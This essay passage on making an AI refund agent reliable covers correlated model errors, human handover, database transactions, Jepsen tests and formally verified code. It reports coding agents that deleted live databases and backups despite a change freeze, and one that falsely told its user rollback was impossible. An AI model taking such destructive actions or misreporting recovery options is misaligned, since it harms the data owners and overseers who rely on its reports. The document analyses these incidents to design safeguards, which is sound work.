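Models from different companies still make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades other models also tends to overrate those weaker than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given.

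*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that related models could outvote the best one when it was right. In both studies, at least one model was usually right, but the vote often failed to pick its answer.

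| Questions | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Images, 17 models | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

The last column is an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), so no vote could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% was more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key, which would make every model appear to fail on the same problem. But Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers.

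For one model checking another, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula. If the models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

probability that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Tests of 15 open models used classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second kind of classifier, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

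Correlation matters more when errors are rare. If two models each accept 1% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.01% of them. With a correlation of 0.26, both accept 0.27%, and with 0.36, both accept 0.37%. If these correlations also hold for such accurate models, using a model from a different family would remove about a quarter of the shared errors, but the rate would still be 27 times what independence predicts.

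Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by company. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a program could compress their answers together. When five dissimilar models decided by majority vote, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. For the refund shop, that would reduce serious failures from eleven a year to about ten.

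A shop can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one was true. If two models accept both claims, they share the error of accepting the false one. The refund shop could ask its checking models whether an account belongs to the customer and, separately, whether it belongs to someone else. This would not expose models whose answers to the two questions are consistent but wrong.

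### When to retry, when to check and when to stop for a person

A retry makes sense if the agent can tell that an action failed, the cause may have passed, and repeating the action does no harm. Looking up an order again after a timeout meets all three conditions. Sending a payment again does not, because the first payment may have gone through and the customer would then be paid twice. The agent should first check whether the payment service has a record of the first payment.

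When the agent retries, it also has to go back far enough to undo the original mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes by agents on long tasks. Errors in carrying out actions made up 45% of the mistakes, and about two thirds of those errors followed from an earlier mistake. One category is repeating a failed action without any meaningful change. If the refund agent opened the wrong order at its third action, repeating its tenth action won't correct that.

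Checks are most valuable just before an action that nobody can undo. Most of the agent's 20 actions only read information, so the agent can still correct a mistake in them later. A database can roll back an unfinished change, but it can't retrieve money from a stranger's account. The shop should therefore have the agent do everything else first, then check the payee, then pay. It could also hold each payment for a day, so customers and staff have time to report a mistake while the shop can still cancel.

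Whether to hand a case to a person depends on the cost of the handover and the harm it may prevent. Suppose a handover costs $5 in staff time and a misdirected refund costs $500. A handover is then worthwhile if the chance of a misdirected refund is above 1 in 100. That chance is 1 in 1,000 for an average case, but 1 in 21 for a refund that the check has rejected.

A system can also stop when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that ran a pair of programs and compared their outputs. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a difference turned the signals red. If the shop ran two agents, each wrong in 1 case in 1,000, they would disagree in at most about 200 cases a year, and staff could easily handle that many. But if the agents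 shared a tenth of their errors, ten wrong payments a year would go through without a disagreement.

For the riskiest cases, the shop can require a person's approval even when every check passes. About 1,000 customers a year ask for their refund to go to a different account, and staff could review each of these requests. But staff also make mistakes, and approving one wrong account among those 1,000 would be enough to use up the owners' limit.

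## What a transactional database guarantees

Checks, retries and votes lower the probability of failure, but a database transaction can rule out one kind of failure, the half-finished change. Suppose the shop's database has a refund account holding $1,000 and a balance for each customer, which a separate program later pays out. A $40 refund takes $40 from the refund account and adds it to the customer's balance. Without a transaction, a power failure between these two steps would make $40 disappear from the books. If the two steps form one transaction, the database carries out both or neither.

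### A power cut in the middle of a refund

Databases make changes in memory first, because writing to disk is slower. A power cut erases the memory but not the disk, so the database also keeps a log, a file that lists the old and new values for each change. Haerder and Reuter's 1983 survey, *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, gives two rules for writing the log. The old value must be in the log on disk before the database overwrites it in the main data files. The new values must be in the log on disk before the database reports that the transaction has succeeded.

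The $40 refund then takes five steps:

1. The program starts a transaction.
2. The database lowers the refund account from $1,000 to $960 in memory and logs the change.
3. It raises the customer's balance from $0 to $40 in memory and logs that change.
4. The program asks the database to commit, which means making the changes permanent. The database adds a commit record to the log and flushes the log, forcing it out of memory and onto the disk.
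5. The database reports success.

The database may copy a changed balance to the main data files at any time after logging it, so a power cut can leave those files out of date or half updated. When the power returns, the database reads the log, redoes the changes of every transaction that has a commit record, and undoes those of every transaction that has none.

| When the power fails | Balances in the data files | Action at restart | Balances afterwards |
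|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2, with nothing on disk yet | $1,000 and $0 | None | $1,000 and $0 |
| After step 3, with one change already in the files | $960 and $0 | Undo | $1,000 and $0 |
| After step 4, with neither change in the files | $1,000 and $0 | Redo | $960 and $40 |

The two balances always add up to $1,000 afterwards. Because the power may fail again during the restart, Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, requires that the database can safely repeat any undo or redo. The database checks a version number on each piece of data and skips any change that is already there.

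If the disk fails, the database needs an older copy of the data and a log stored elsewhere, which it uses to redo all transactions committed since that copy was made. In *Modern techniques for transaction-oriented database recovery*, Sauer (2019) describes recovery as having been a "solved problem" for at least 25 years.

### Atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability

Gray takes three properties of transactions from contract law. Atomicity means that a transaction happens completely or not at all, just as a contract binds all its parties or none. Consistency means that a transaction obeys the rules for the data, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid. Durability means that nothing can revoke a committed transaction and its effects survive later failures.

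Haerder and Reuter add isolation and call the four properties ACID, after their initials. Isolation hides a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. Without it, one program could add $40 to a customer's balance, and another could pay the $40 out before the first program's transaction had committed. If the database then undid that transaction, the shop would have paid out money that was never in the account. Databases commonly prevent this by locking the data a transaction has changed, so other transactions have to wait.

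### Why a million refunds are as safe as one

Suppose a crash interrupts 1 refund in 10,000. If every interruption left a refund half finished, a million refunds would include about 100 half-finished ones. With transactions there would be none, because the database undoes or redoes each interrupted refund after the crash.

The chain formula still applies, but the failure rate per refund is zero, and (1 − 0)ⁿ is 1 however large n is. Unlike a test result, the argument for that zero covers every moment at which the power could fail, so it holds however likely a failure is at each moment. The guarantee never depended on crashes being rare. In 1983, Haerder and Reuter expected several system crashes a week and the loss of a disk once or twice a year.

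A transactional database does not guarantee that a refund succeeds. Gray reports that at least 1 transaction in 100 fails because of errors in data entry or authorisation, and Haerder and Reuter cite 3% as the share of all transactions that end abnormally. The database undoes these transactions so that the agent can retry from a clean state, but if nobody retries, the customer does not get the refund.

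### Faults outside the fault model

A guarantee holds under a fault model, which lists the failures that may occur. Haerder and Reuter list three: a transaction that cannot finish, a crash that erases memory, and the loss of a disk. They add that for any set of failures one can think of, "there is at least one that was forgotten". Designers also leave out some failures deliberately because protecting against them would cost too much.

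For faults that the list leaves out, reliability is again a matter of probability. The simplest example is losing every copy of the data. Gray considers disks that fail about once a year and take an hour to replace. If the shop kept two copies on separate disks that failed independently, both disks would be down at the same time about once in 3,000 years. A more realistic estimate is 800 years, and a system with eight such pairs would have one pair unavailable about once a century.

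Cloud providers now publish much lower failure rates. Amazon designs its S3 storage service to keep 99.999999999% of objects over a year, so a customer with 10 million objects should lose one every 10,000 years on average. That figure doesn't cover objects that the customer's own programs delete.

Hardware and operating systems can also fail silently. In 2018, PostgreSQL's developers learned that Linux could report a failed flush once and then report success when the database tried again, although the data had never reached the disk. They changed PostgreSQL to stop after a failed flush and recover from its log. Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes calculated wrongly without raising an error. If such a core miscalculated the customer's new balance as $400, the database would store that amount as reliably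 as the correct one.

### What tests of real databases have found

Even if the fault model is adequate, the database may not do what its makers promise. Jepsen, a research organisation that has tested databases since 2013, runs random transactions on groups of servers while killing programs and cutting network connections. It then searches the results for contradictions, such as a committed value that later disappears.

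Galera Cluster keeps copies of a MariaDB database on several servers. MariaDB promised "no lost transactions" in its documentation, but also recommended a setting under which a server reports success before flushing its log to disk, because another server would have the data. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested what happened when all three servers in a cluster crashed at about the same time. In one run lasting a minute, the cluster lost nine values that it had reported as saved. Floods, lightning or a cooling failure could make real servers crash together in the same way.

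With the safer setting, losses were much rarer. They appeared once every few hours of testing, when crashes coincided with network failures, and Kingsbury thought they were unlikely to affect ordinary users. But the cluster also failed to provide the promised isolation when nothing had failed. In a "lost update", two refunds might both read the refund account's balance as $1,000. One then sets it to $960 and the other to $970, so the final balance reflects only one refund. All four problems Kingsbury found were unresolved when the report appeared.

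Some losses follow from a deliberate choice of speed over safety. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025) found that NATS, a system for passing messages between programs, flushed its data to disk only once every two minutes by default. A single power failure, combined with a network fault or a stalled program, could therefore cause NATS to lose messages it had reported as safe. Synadia, the company behind NATS, replied that operators can change the interval to choose between performance and durability.

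Isolation involves a similar choice, since most databases offer weaker settings that let more transactions run at once. The names of these settings can mislead. Jepsen found in 2023 that MySQL's "repeatable read" did not make reads repeatable. *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports that healthy groups of servers occasionally allowed a "long fork", in which two readers see two changes in opposite orders. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, replied that ordinary PostgreSQL behaves the same way and that PostgreSQL's developers had discussed this as early as 2013.

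In 2020, Jepsen found an error in PostgreSQL's strictest isolation setting that had apparently been there since version 9.1, released in 2011. That same year, it found no violations in the transactions of etcd, a small database that other systems use to coordinate their work. One of Jepsen's latest reports lists 96 problems in ParticleDB, a newer database "built for and with AI". Its developers have since fixed nearly all of them.

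As with the faults in the refund calculator, how often these faults cause failures depends on how people use the database. A lost update happens only when two transactions change the same data at nearly the same time, so the shop would see more of them in the January rush than on a quiet day. A clean Jepsen report is weaker evidence than a proof, because such tests can find errors but can't show that none remain. The shop can reduce the risk by using a well-tested version, choosing strict settings for flushing and isolation, and keeping a copy of its data with another provider.

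### Carrying out a bad instruction perfectly

A transaction guarantees that the database carries out an instruction completely, but not that the instruction is correct. If the agent mistakenly asks to send $40 to a stranger, the database moves all $40, keeps the books balanced and preserves the payment through a power cut.

Durability can then harm the shop. Haerder and Reuter treat every committed transaction as correct by definition, so the shop can remove the effects of a transaction that contained wrong data only by running a second one to reverse it. Gray estimated in 1981 that systems suffered about one operator error a year and several errors in application programs. These had become the main limit on reliability because hardware and system software were already protected. An AI agent can make both kinds of error because it operates systems and writes programs.

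In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted the live database mentioned earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but evidently only as an instruction to the agent, since nothing stopped the deletion.

The agent then replied, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. However, there had been no barrier between the agent's workspace and the live data. After the incident, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists a separate way to restore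 each kind of database.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

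The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway asked for no confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access token also had broad permissions, so a mistake in a test environment could affect the live one. No database setting would have prevented the deletion, because the request deleted the storage underneath the database.

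Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, and early reports described the loss as permanent. A few days later, Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and would apply its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely. PocketOS was fortunate, because its own backups were gone and recovery depended entirely on Railway.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports a third case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

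Three cases of agents deleting databases that reached the news show that denying an agent permission to do something is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to, and that a backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. These cases can't show how often agents delete databases.

### Staging changes before they count

An agent's mistakes are easier to contain if it makes its changes inside a transaction and an ordinary program checks them before the commit. If a refund should alter one order and the agent has altered 1,200, the program aborts the transaction and the database restores the old values. Gray points out that this requires nothing extra, because the database must already be able to undo changes.

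But the transaction has to be short. An agent might spend several minutes reading messages and looking up orders, and if it held locks all that time, other transactions that need the same data would have to wait. Two transactions can also deadlock, each waiting for the other, and the database then has to abort one of them. According to Gray, the frequency of deadlocks rises with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so transactions ten times as large would cause about 10,000 times as many deadlocks.

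It is therefore better for the agent to finish its work first and propose a list of changes, which a program then makes in one quick transaction. The program must check that the facts behind the proposal still hold. If a member of staff has refunded the order in the meantime, the program should reject the proposal as out of date.

For larger jobs, such as reorganising the whole database, the agent can work on a copy and a person can review the result. This would have made all three deletions harmless if the agent could not reach the live database or its backups.

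### Retries without a second payment

The power can fail after the database has committed the $40 refund but before the agent receives confirmation. If the agent then retries the refund, the database will treat the second attempt as a new transaction and credit another $40.

To prevent this, the shop can give every refund a unique number and have the database reject any number it has already recorded. The number must identify the refund rather than the attempt, for example by combining the order number with the item returned. If the agent made up a new number for each attempt, the database would accept both. When a retry arrives with a number already recorded, the database can report that the refund is already complete.

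Software that automatically retries transactions can introduce errors. In 2024, Jepsen traced lost updates in its tests of the etcd database to jetcd, a program that connects applications to etcd. Jetcd sometimes submitted a transaction more than once, and could report that a transaction had failed when it had committed.

### Emails and payments already sent

A database can undo only what it controls. Gray calls actions that nobody can undo "real" actions, and gives those of cash dispensers and aircraft wings as examples. Refunding a bank card and emailing a customer are also real actions, so they should wait until the transaction commits. For a refund, the transaction that records it also records the payment as due, and a separate program sends the money after the commit. If the transaction aborts, the payment is never recorded as due, so the program doesn't send it.

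The database and the bank can therefore disagree about whether a payment was sent. Suppose the program sends a payment, but the power fails before the program marks it as sent. After the restart, the database still lists the payment as waiting, so the program sends it again. Gray's solution is to number these actions too, so that the receiver can discard duplicates. This works for payments if the bank's system checks the numbers. An ordinary email system may deliver both copies, but a second confirmation email does little harm.

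Two databases can commit together by a procedure called two-phase commit, which Gray compares to a wedding. A coordinator first checks whether each database is ready, and makes the change final only if both are. The bank would have to take part, and even then the procedure would ensure only that the shop and the bank recorded the same payment, not that the payee was correct.

When a task involves several organisations, each completes its own part before the whole task is finished. Gray's example is a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. No database can roll all of this back, so the agent's system keeps a compensating transaction for each booking, such as a cancellation, and runs these if the trip does not go ahead. Gray suggests that, as a last resort, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

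The same plan suits an AI agent whose task runs over hours or days. Each action that others can see needs a recorded way to reverse it. An action that can't be reversed, such as sending money to a stranger, has to be checked beforehand. Programs called workflow engines track such tasks and resume them after a crash, but they can have faults too. Jepsen's tests of one engine, Orkes Conductor, found three serious errors that could cause it to lose a task it had accepted or mark the task as complete without running it. The developers have fixed all three.

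### A rule that pays only the original card

The shop can now turn its most important check into a rule of the database. Each order already records the card used to pay for it. The new rule rejects a refund to any other payee, and the payment program sends money only for refunds in the database. The agent needs permission to add refunds, but must not be able to change the rule, edit the recorded card or contact the payment service directly.

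The agent chose the wrong payee 100 times a year, and 90 of those payees were accounts that had not paid for the order. The earlier check let about one of these through. The database applies its rule to every refund, so it blocks all 90, whatever the agent writes and however often it tries. The rule also blocks the refund if a fraudster's message persuades the agent to pay an account the fraudster chose.

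The rule still accepts the other ten, in which the agent has opened another customer's order. The shop could block these with a second rule requiring that the order belong to the logged-in customer. The website would have to record who logged in, because a customer number supplied by the agent could contain the same mistake.

The card rule also blocks refunds for the 1,000 or so customers a year who ask for a different account, so staff would have to handle those refunds through a separate procedure.

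For all other refunds, a payment now goes to the wrong person only if the agent chooses wrongly and the rules also fail. The rules could fail because of wrong data, a fault in the database or an error in their own code, though a proof could rule out the last of these. Suppose a developer switches both rules off for one day a year while changing the database. The agent handles about 274 cases that day and, at its usual rate, misdirects 0.27 refunds on average. Under Littlewood and Strigini's cautious method, all 274 cases would count as failures, because the assumption behind the guarantee was broken. The lower figure is more realistic, but it is still over a quarter of the owners' limit, and it holds only if the agent's error rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000.

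## What a proof of correct code guarantees

The database's payment rules stop a misdirected refund only if their code is correct. The shop can test that code, but tests cover only the inputs tried. In formal verification, a program checks a proof that the code meets a written specification for every possible input.

### A proof about six lines of code

Suppose the refund calculator ends with a step that keeps each refund within the money the customer paid. All amounts are whole cents.

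```
function capped(paid, refunded, requested):
    left = paid − refunded
    if requested < left:
        return requested
    else:
        return left
```

The specification requires that, before the step runs, *refunded* lies between 0 and *paid* and *requested* is not negative. This is the precondition. The postcondition, which must hold afterwards, is that the result is not negative and *refunded* plus the result is no more than *paid*.

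The proof covers both paths through the code. If *requested* is less than *left*, the result is *requested*. This is not negative, by the precondition, and adding it to *refunded* gives less than *refunded* + *left*, which equals *paid*. Otherwise the result is *left*. This is not negative because *refunded* is at most *paid*, and adding it to *refunded* gives exactly *paid*. Every input takes one of these paths, so the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition.

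Three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) combinations. The proof covers all of them with two cases, whereas testing each one would take 2.5 trillion years at a billion tests per second.

But a function that always returned 0 would meet the same specification, and no customer would get a refund. The shop has to add to the specification that the result equals the smaller of *requested* and *left*. Even then, the calculator's gift-card fault would remain, because it sends the right total to the wrong place and the specification covers only totals.

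The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers have no upper limit. Suppose a programmer replaces the test with "if *refunded* + *requested* ≤ *paid*", which looks equivalent. Many computers store such numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. If a customer who has already received 100 cents requests that maximum amount, the sum can wrap round to a negative number, pass the test and produce a refund of about $21 million. A proof would expose this error only if it modelled arithmetic as the machine performs it.

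Real proofs run to thousands of steps, so people write them with a proof assistant such as Coq, now called Rocq. The user gives commands that build a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) point out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that it therefore doesn't matter how the commands work, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof.

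### seL4, a verified operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel is the part that controls the hardware, and a fault there can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what was, to their knowledge, the first proof of correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

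The proof shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. It defines when a state of the C program matches a state of the specification, then shows that whenever the two match and the program takes a step, the specification permits a step after which they match again. This required more than 150 invariants, which are facts that every operation has to preserve, such as that each reference points to an object of the right type.

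If the assumptions hold, seL4 cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or let a malformed request take control of it. The proof holds whatever other programs do, even if they are malicious.

The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Later changes also took a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

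Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the code before the main verification began. The verification found another 144. This comparison slightly understates what testing could find, since nobody had tested the code systematically, but many of the 144 were simple typing errors that had gone unnoticed in ordinary use.

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were all correct. Later work has removed the need for some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds a proof that the binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C code. *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, by Trustworthy Systems, lists later extensions to system start-up and to more kinds of processor.

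### CompCert, a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can undo everything that somebody proved about the source. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states its main theorem, which in words is:

if CompCert produces code from a program, and the program never performs an undefined operation, then the code behaves as the program does.

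Reading past the end of an array and following a null pointer are examples of undefined operations. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful. In Leroy's tests, code compiled by CompCert ran 12% slower than code compiled by GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's second optimisation level.

The first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, three quarters of which were proof. By 2018, these figures had grown to about six person-years and 100,000 lines, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

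One step in CompCert assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers. The usual method for this is hard to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unproved version and passes the result to a small checker that Leroy did prove correct. If the checker finds two variables in conflict, compilation stops. The payment rules check the refund agent's choices in the same way. Nobody can prove that the agent will choose the right payee, but a proved rule can reject a wrong one.

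Nuclear engineers use CompCert to compile software that shuts down reactors. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the company Framatome does this. Engineers draw the control logic as a diagram, and a program turns it into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that the C contains the same blocks and connections as the diagram, in a valid order. CompCert compiles the C only after this check. In a variant of CompCert, Berard and Kreckel also replaced an unproved memory-copying routine with a proved one.

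A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof relies on but does not establish. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides it into models of components such as the processor, components that nobody has modelled, and the tools that check the proof. Researchers keep removing items from it. *Granite* (2026) proves the circuit design of a processor, so a proof about software does not have to assume that the design is correct. *Granite* still assumes a model of the memory, and a worn chip can miscalculate even if its design has been proved correct.

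### Where bugs in verified software turn up

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

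CompCert also had bugs at first, but in different places. Six were in an unverified part that prepared the source code for the verified stages. Two more arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next program in the sequence rejected the faulty instructions, so neither bug silently produced a wrong program. Yang and colleagues found most of their GCC bugs in the stages that optimise code, but found none in those stages of CompCert. After the developers extended the proof to more of the early stages, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong code.

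In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16 bugs. The table combines their count with Yang and colleagues' count but leaves out a few crashes in CompCert.

| Location of the bug | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
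|---|---|---|
| Specification or model | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified code and its surroundings | 6 | 11 |
| Logic that the proof covers | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the second column were in code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi could only handle a client's request that arrived in one piece, and crashed when it arrived in two. Chapar applied an update again if the network delivered it twice. One crash did happen inside a function generated from verified code. The proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

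IronFleet's specification had a bug. It did not require the code to ignore repeated requests, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. In the refund shop's payment system, the same gap would let a developer remove the protection against paying twice without failing verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and understood that the property they had proved did not cover repeated requests.

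The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. If the part that searches for proofs crashed, this program reported success, even for code that asserted something false. IronFleet's developers distributed it with incompatible files that caused this crash.

The researchers spent over eight months looking for errors in how the servers coordinate, which is notoriously hard to program, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors. The proofs evidently worked where they applied, and the bugs clustered in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed some bugs.

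Ordinary tests can cover those edges. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for gaps in specifications by disabling random parts of a program and rerunning the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. The shop could manually delete the line that compares the payee with the original card and check that the proof then fails.

### Software that may be perfect

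A proof therefore leaves some doubt, which the shop needs to combine with the agent's failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby do this for a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random request, and q_B the probability that B is not perfect. An accident requires both channels to fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. Then

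probability that both fail ≤ p_A × q_B.

Two failure rates can't be multiplied in this way, because requests that make one channel fail tend to make the other fail too, as happened with the separately written programs. Imperfection is a property of the whole program and is the same for every request. The agent's failure on a confusing message is evidence about the message, but not about whether the payment rule has a fault somewhere. Once p_A and q_B are known, the agent's failure and the payment rule's imperfection are independent events, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

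The agent chooses the wrong payee in 1 case in 1,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the payment rule is imperfect, then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000,

which is exactly the owners' limit of one serious failure a year. (The 0.27 a year from the day when a developer switches the rules off would take the total just over it.)

This average combines two very different cases. There is a 99% chance that the rule is perfect and never lets a wrong payment through, and a 1% chance that it is flawed and, in the worst case, lets through all 100 wrong payments a year. The shop can limit the damage, because a single misdirected refund would prove the rule flawed and give the owners a reason to stop the agent.

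Being perfect also requires more than being proved correct. The card rule could have a flawless proof and still allow the ten wrong payments a year that only the rule about the logged-in customer blocks. The payment rule can count as possibly perfect only if it includes both checks.

### When both channels share a mistake

The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may also be linked. If the agent fails in a surprising way, the shop may have misunderstood its own requirements, and the payment rule may be based on the same misunderstanding. For example, the website might record the wrong customer as logged in, and both the agent and the rule would rely on that record.

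Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such shared errors and assume that if one exists, the system always fails:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × q_B.

| Chance of a shared error, C | Average serious failures a year, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 |

The last figure is higher than the 100 failures the agent would cause with no rule because the formula treats a shared error as misdirecting every refund, whereas a real one would probably affect only some orders. Further proof about the rule's code still cannot lower C. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value of C for a well-designed safety system, and mention that British nuclear guidance advises against claiming a lower value for shared causes.

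The 1 in 100 figure also needs evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the record of similar earlier systems as evidence. By the formula for a developer's record, an assessor who started with no knowledge would need 98 comparable rules without a fault to reach 1 in 100.

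Testers found bugs in CompCert and all three distributed systems, so 1 in 100 would be very optimistic for a whole verified system. It is more plausible for a rule of a few lines inside a well-tested database, as long as the assessor also counts the code that supplies the rule with its data. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a follow-up on two-channel systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement by allowing a channel to be "quasi-perfect", meaning that it may fail, but extremely rarely.

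Littlewood and Rushby quote a simple rule for an assessor who has only confidence levels: multiply the claims and add the doubts. Suppose the shop is 95% confident that the agent misdirects fewer than 1 refund in 1,000, and 90% confident that the chance of an imperfect rule is below 1 in 100. The shop can then be 85% confident that the combined probability is below 1 in 100,000.

### What can be proved about a neural network

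The agent's model is itself a program, and a very regular one. Most of its work consists of multiplying, adding and applying simple functions, so mathematicians can prove things about it in principle. Consider a tiny network that scores the risk of fraud from two inputs, x and y:

score = max(0, x − y) + max(0, x + y − 1).

Suppose x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then x − y and x + y − 1 are each at most 0.2, so the score is at most 0.4. If the alarm goes off at 0.5, this proves that none of the infinitely many inputs in that range will set it off.

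The bound is also too high. The first term reaches 0.2 only when y is 0.4, and the second only when y is 0.6, so the true maximum is 0.2. If the alarm were set at 0.3, the simple argument would fail to prove the claim, although the claim is true. An exact proof can consider separately whether each "max" gives zero, which means four cases here. With 300 such units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, and the proof has to rule out most of them in large groups. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for experimental networks of that size that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

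Language models are many orders of magnitude larger than the collision-avoidance networks, and their correct behavior is also harder to define. Those networks have a few numerical inputs, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write down which advice is acceptable in which situation. Nobody can write down which replies to a customer's message are helpful, because the same words may be a joke, a threat or a request for a refund. A definition that told these apart would have to interpret the message, which is most of the agent's task.

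Leroy met a small version of this problem in CompCert's parser, which works out the structure of the source text. A correct parser is hard to define because the text has no precise meaning until it is parsed. Customers' messages don't even have a published standard, as programming languages do. The shop could define a helpful reply as one that a second AI model approves, but the proof would then guarantee only that replies match that model's judgments, including its mistaken ones.

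Narrower properties are easy to specify: the refund is no more than the price, the payee is the original payer, and no refund happens twice. A program proved correct can enforce all three on the agent's output without any proof about the model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

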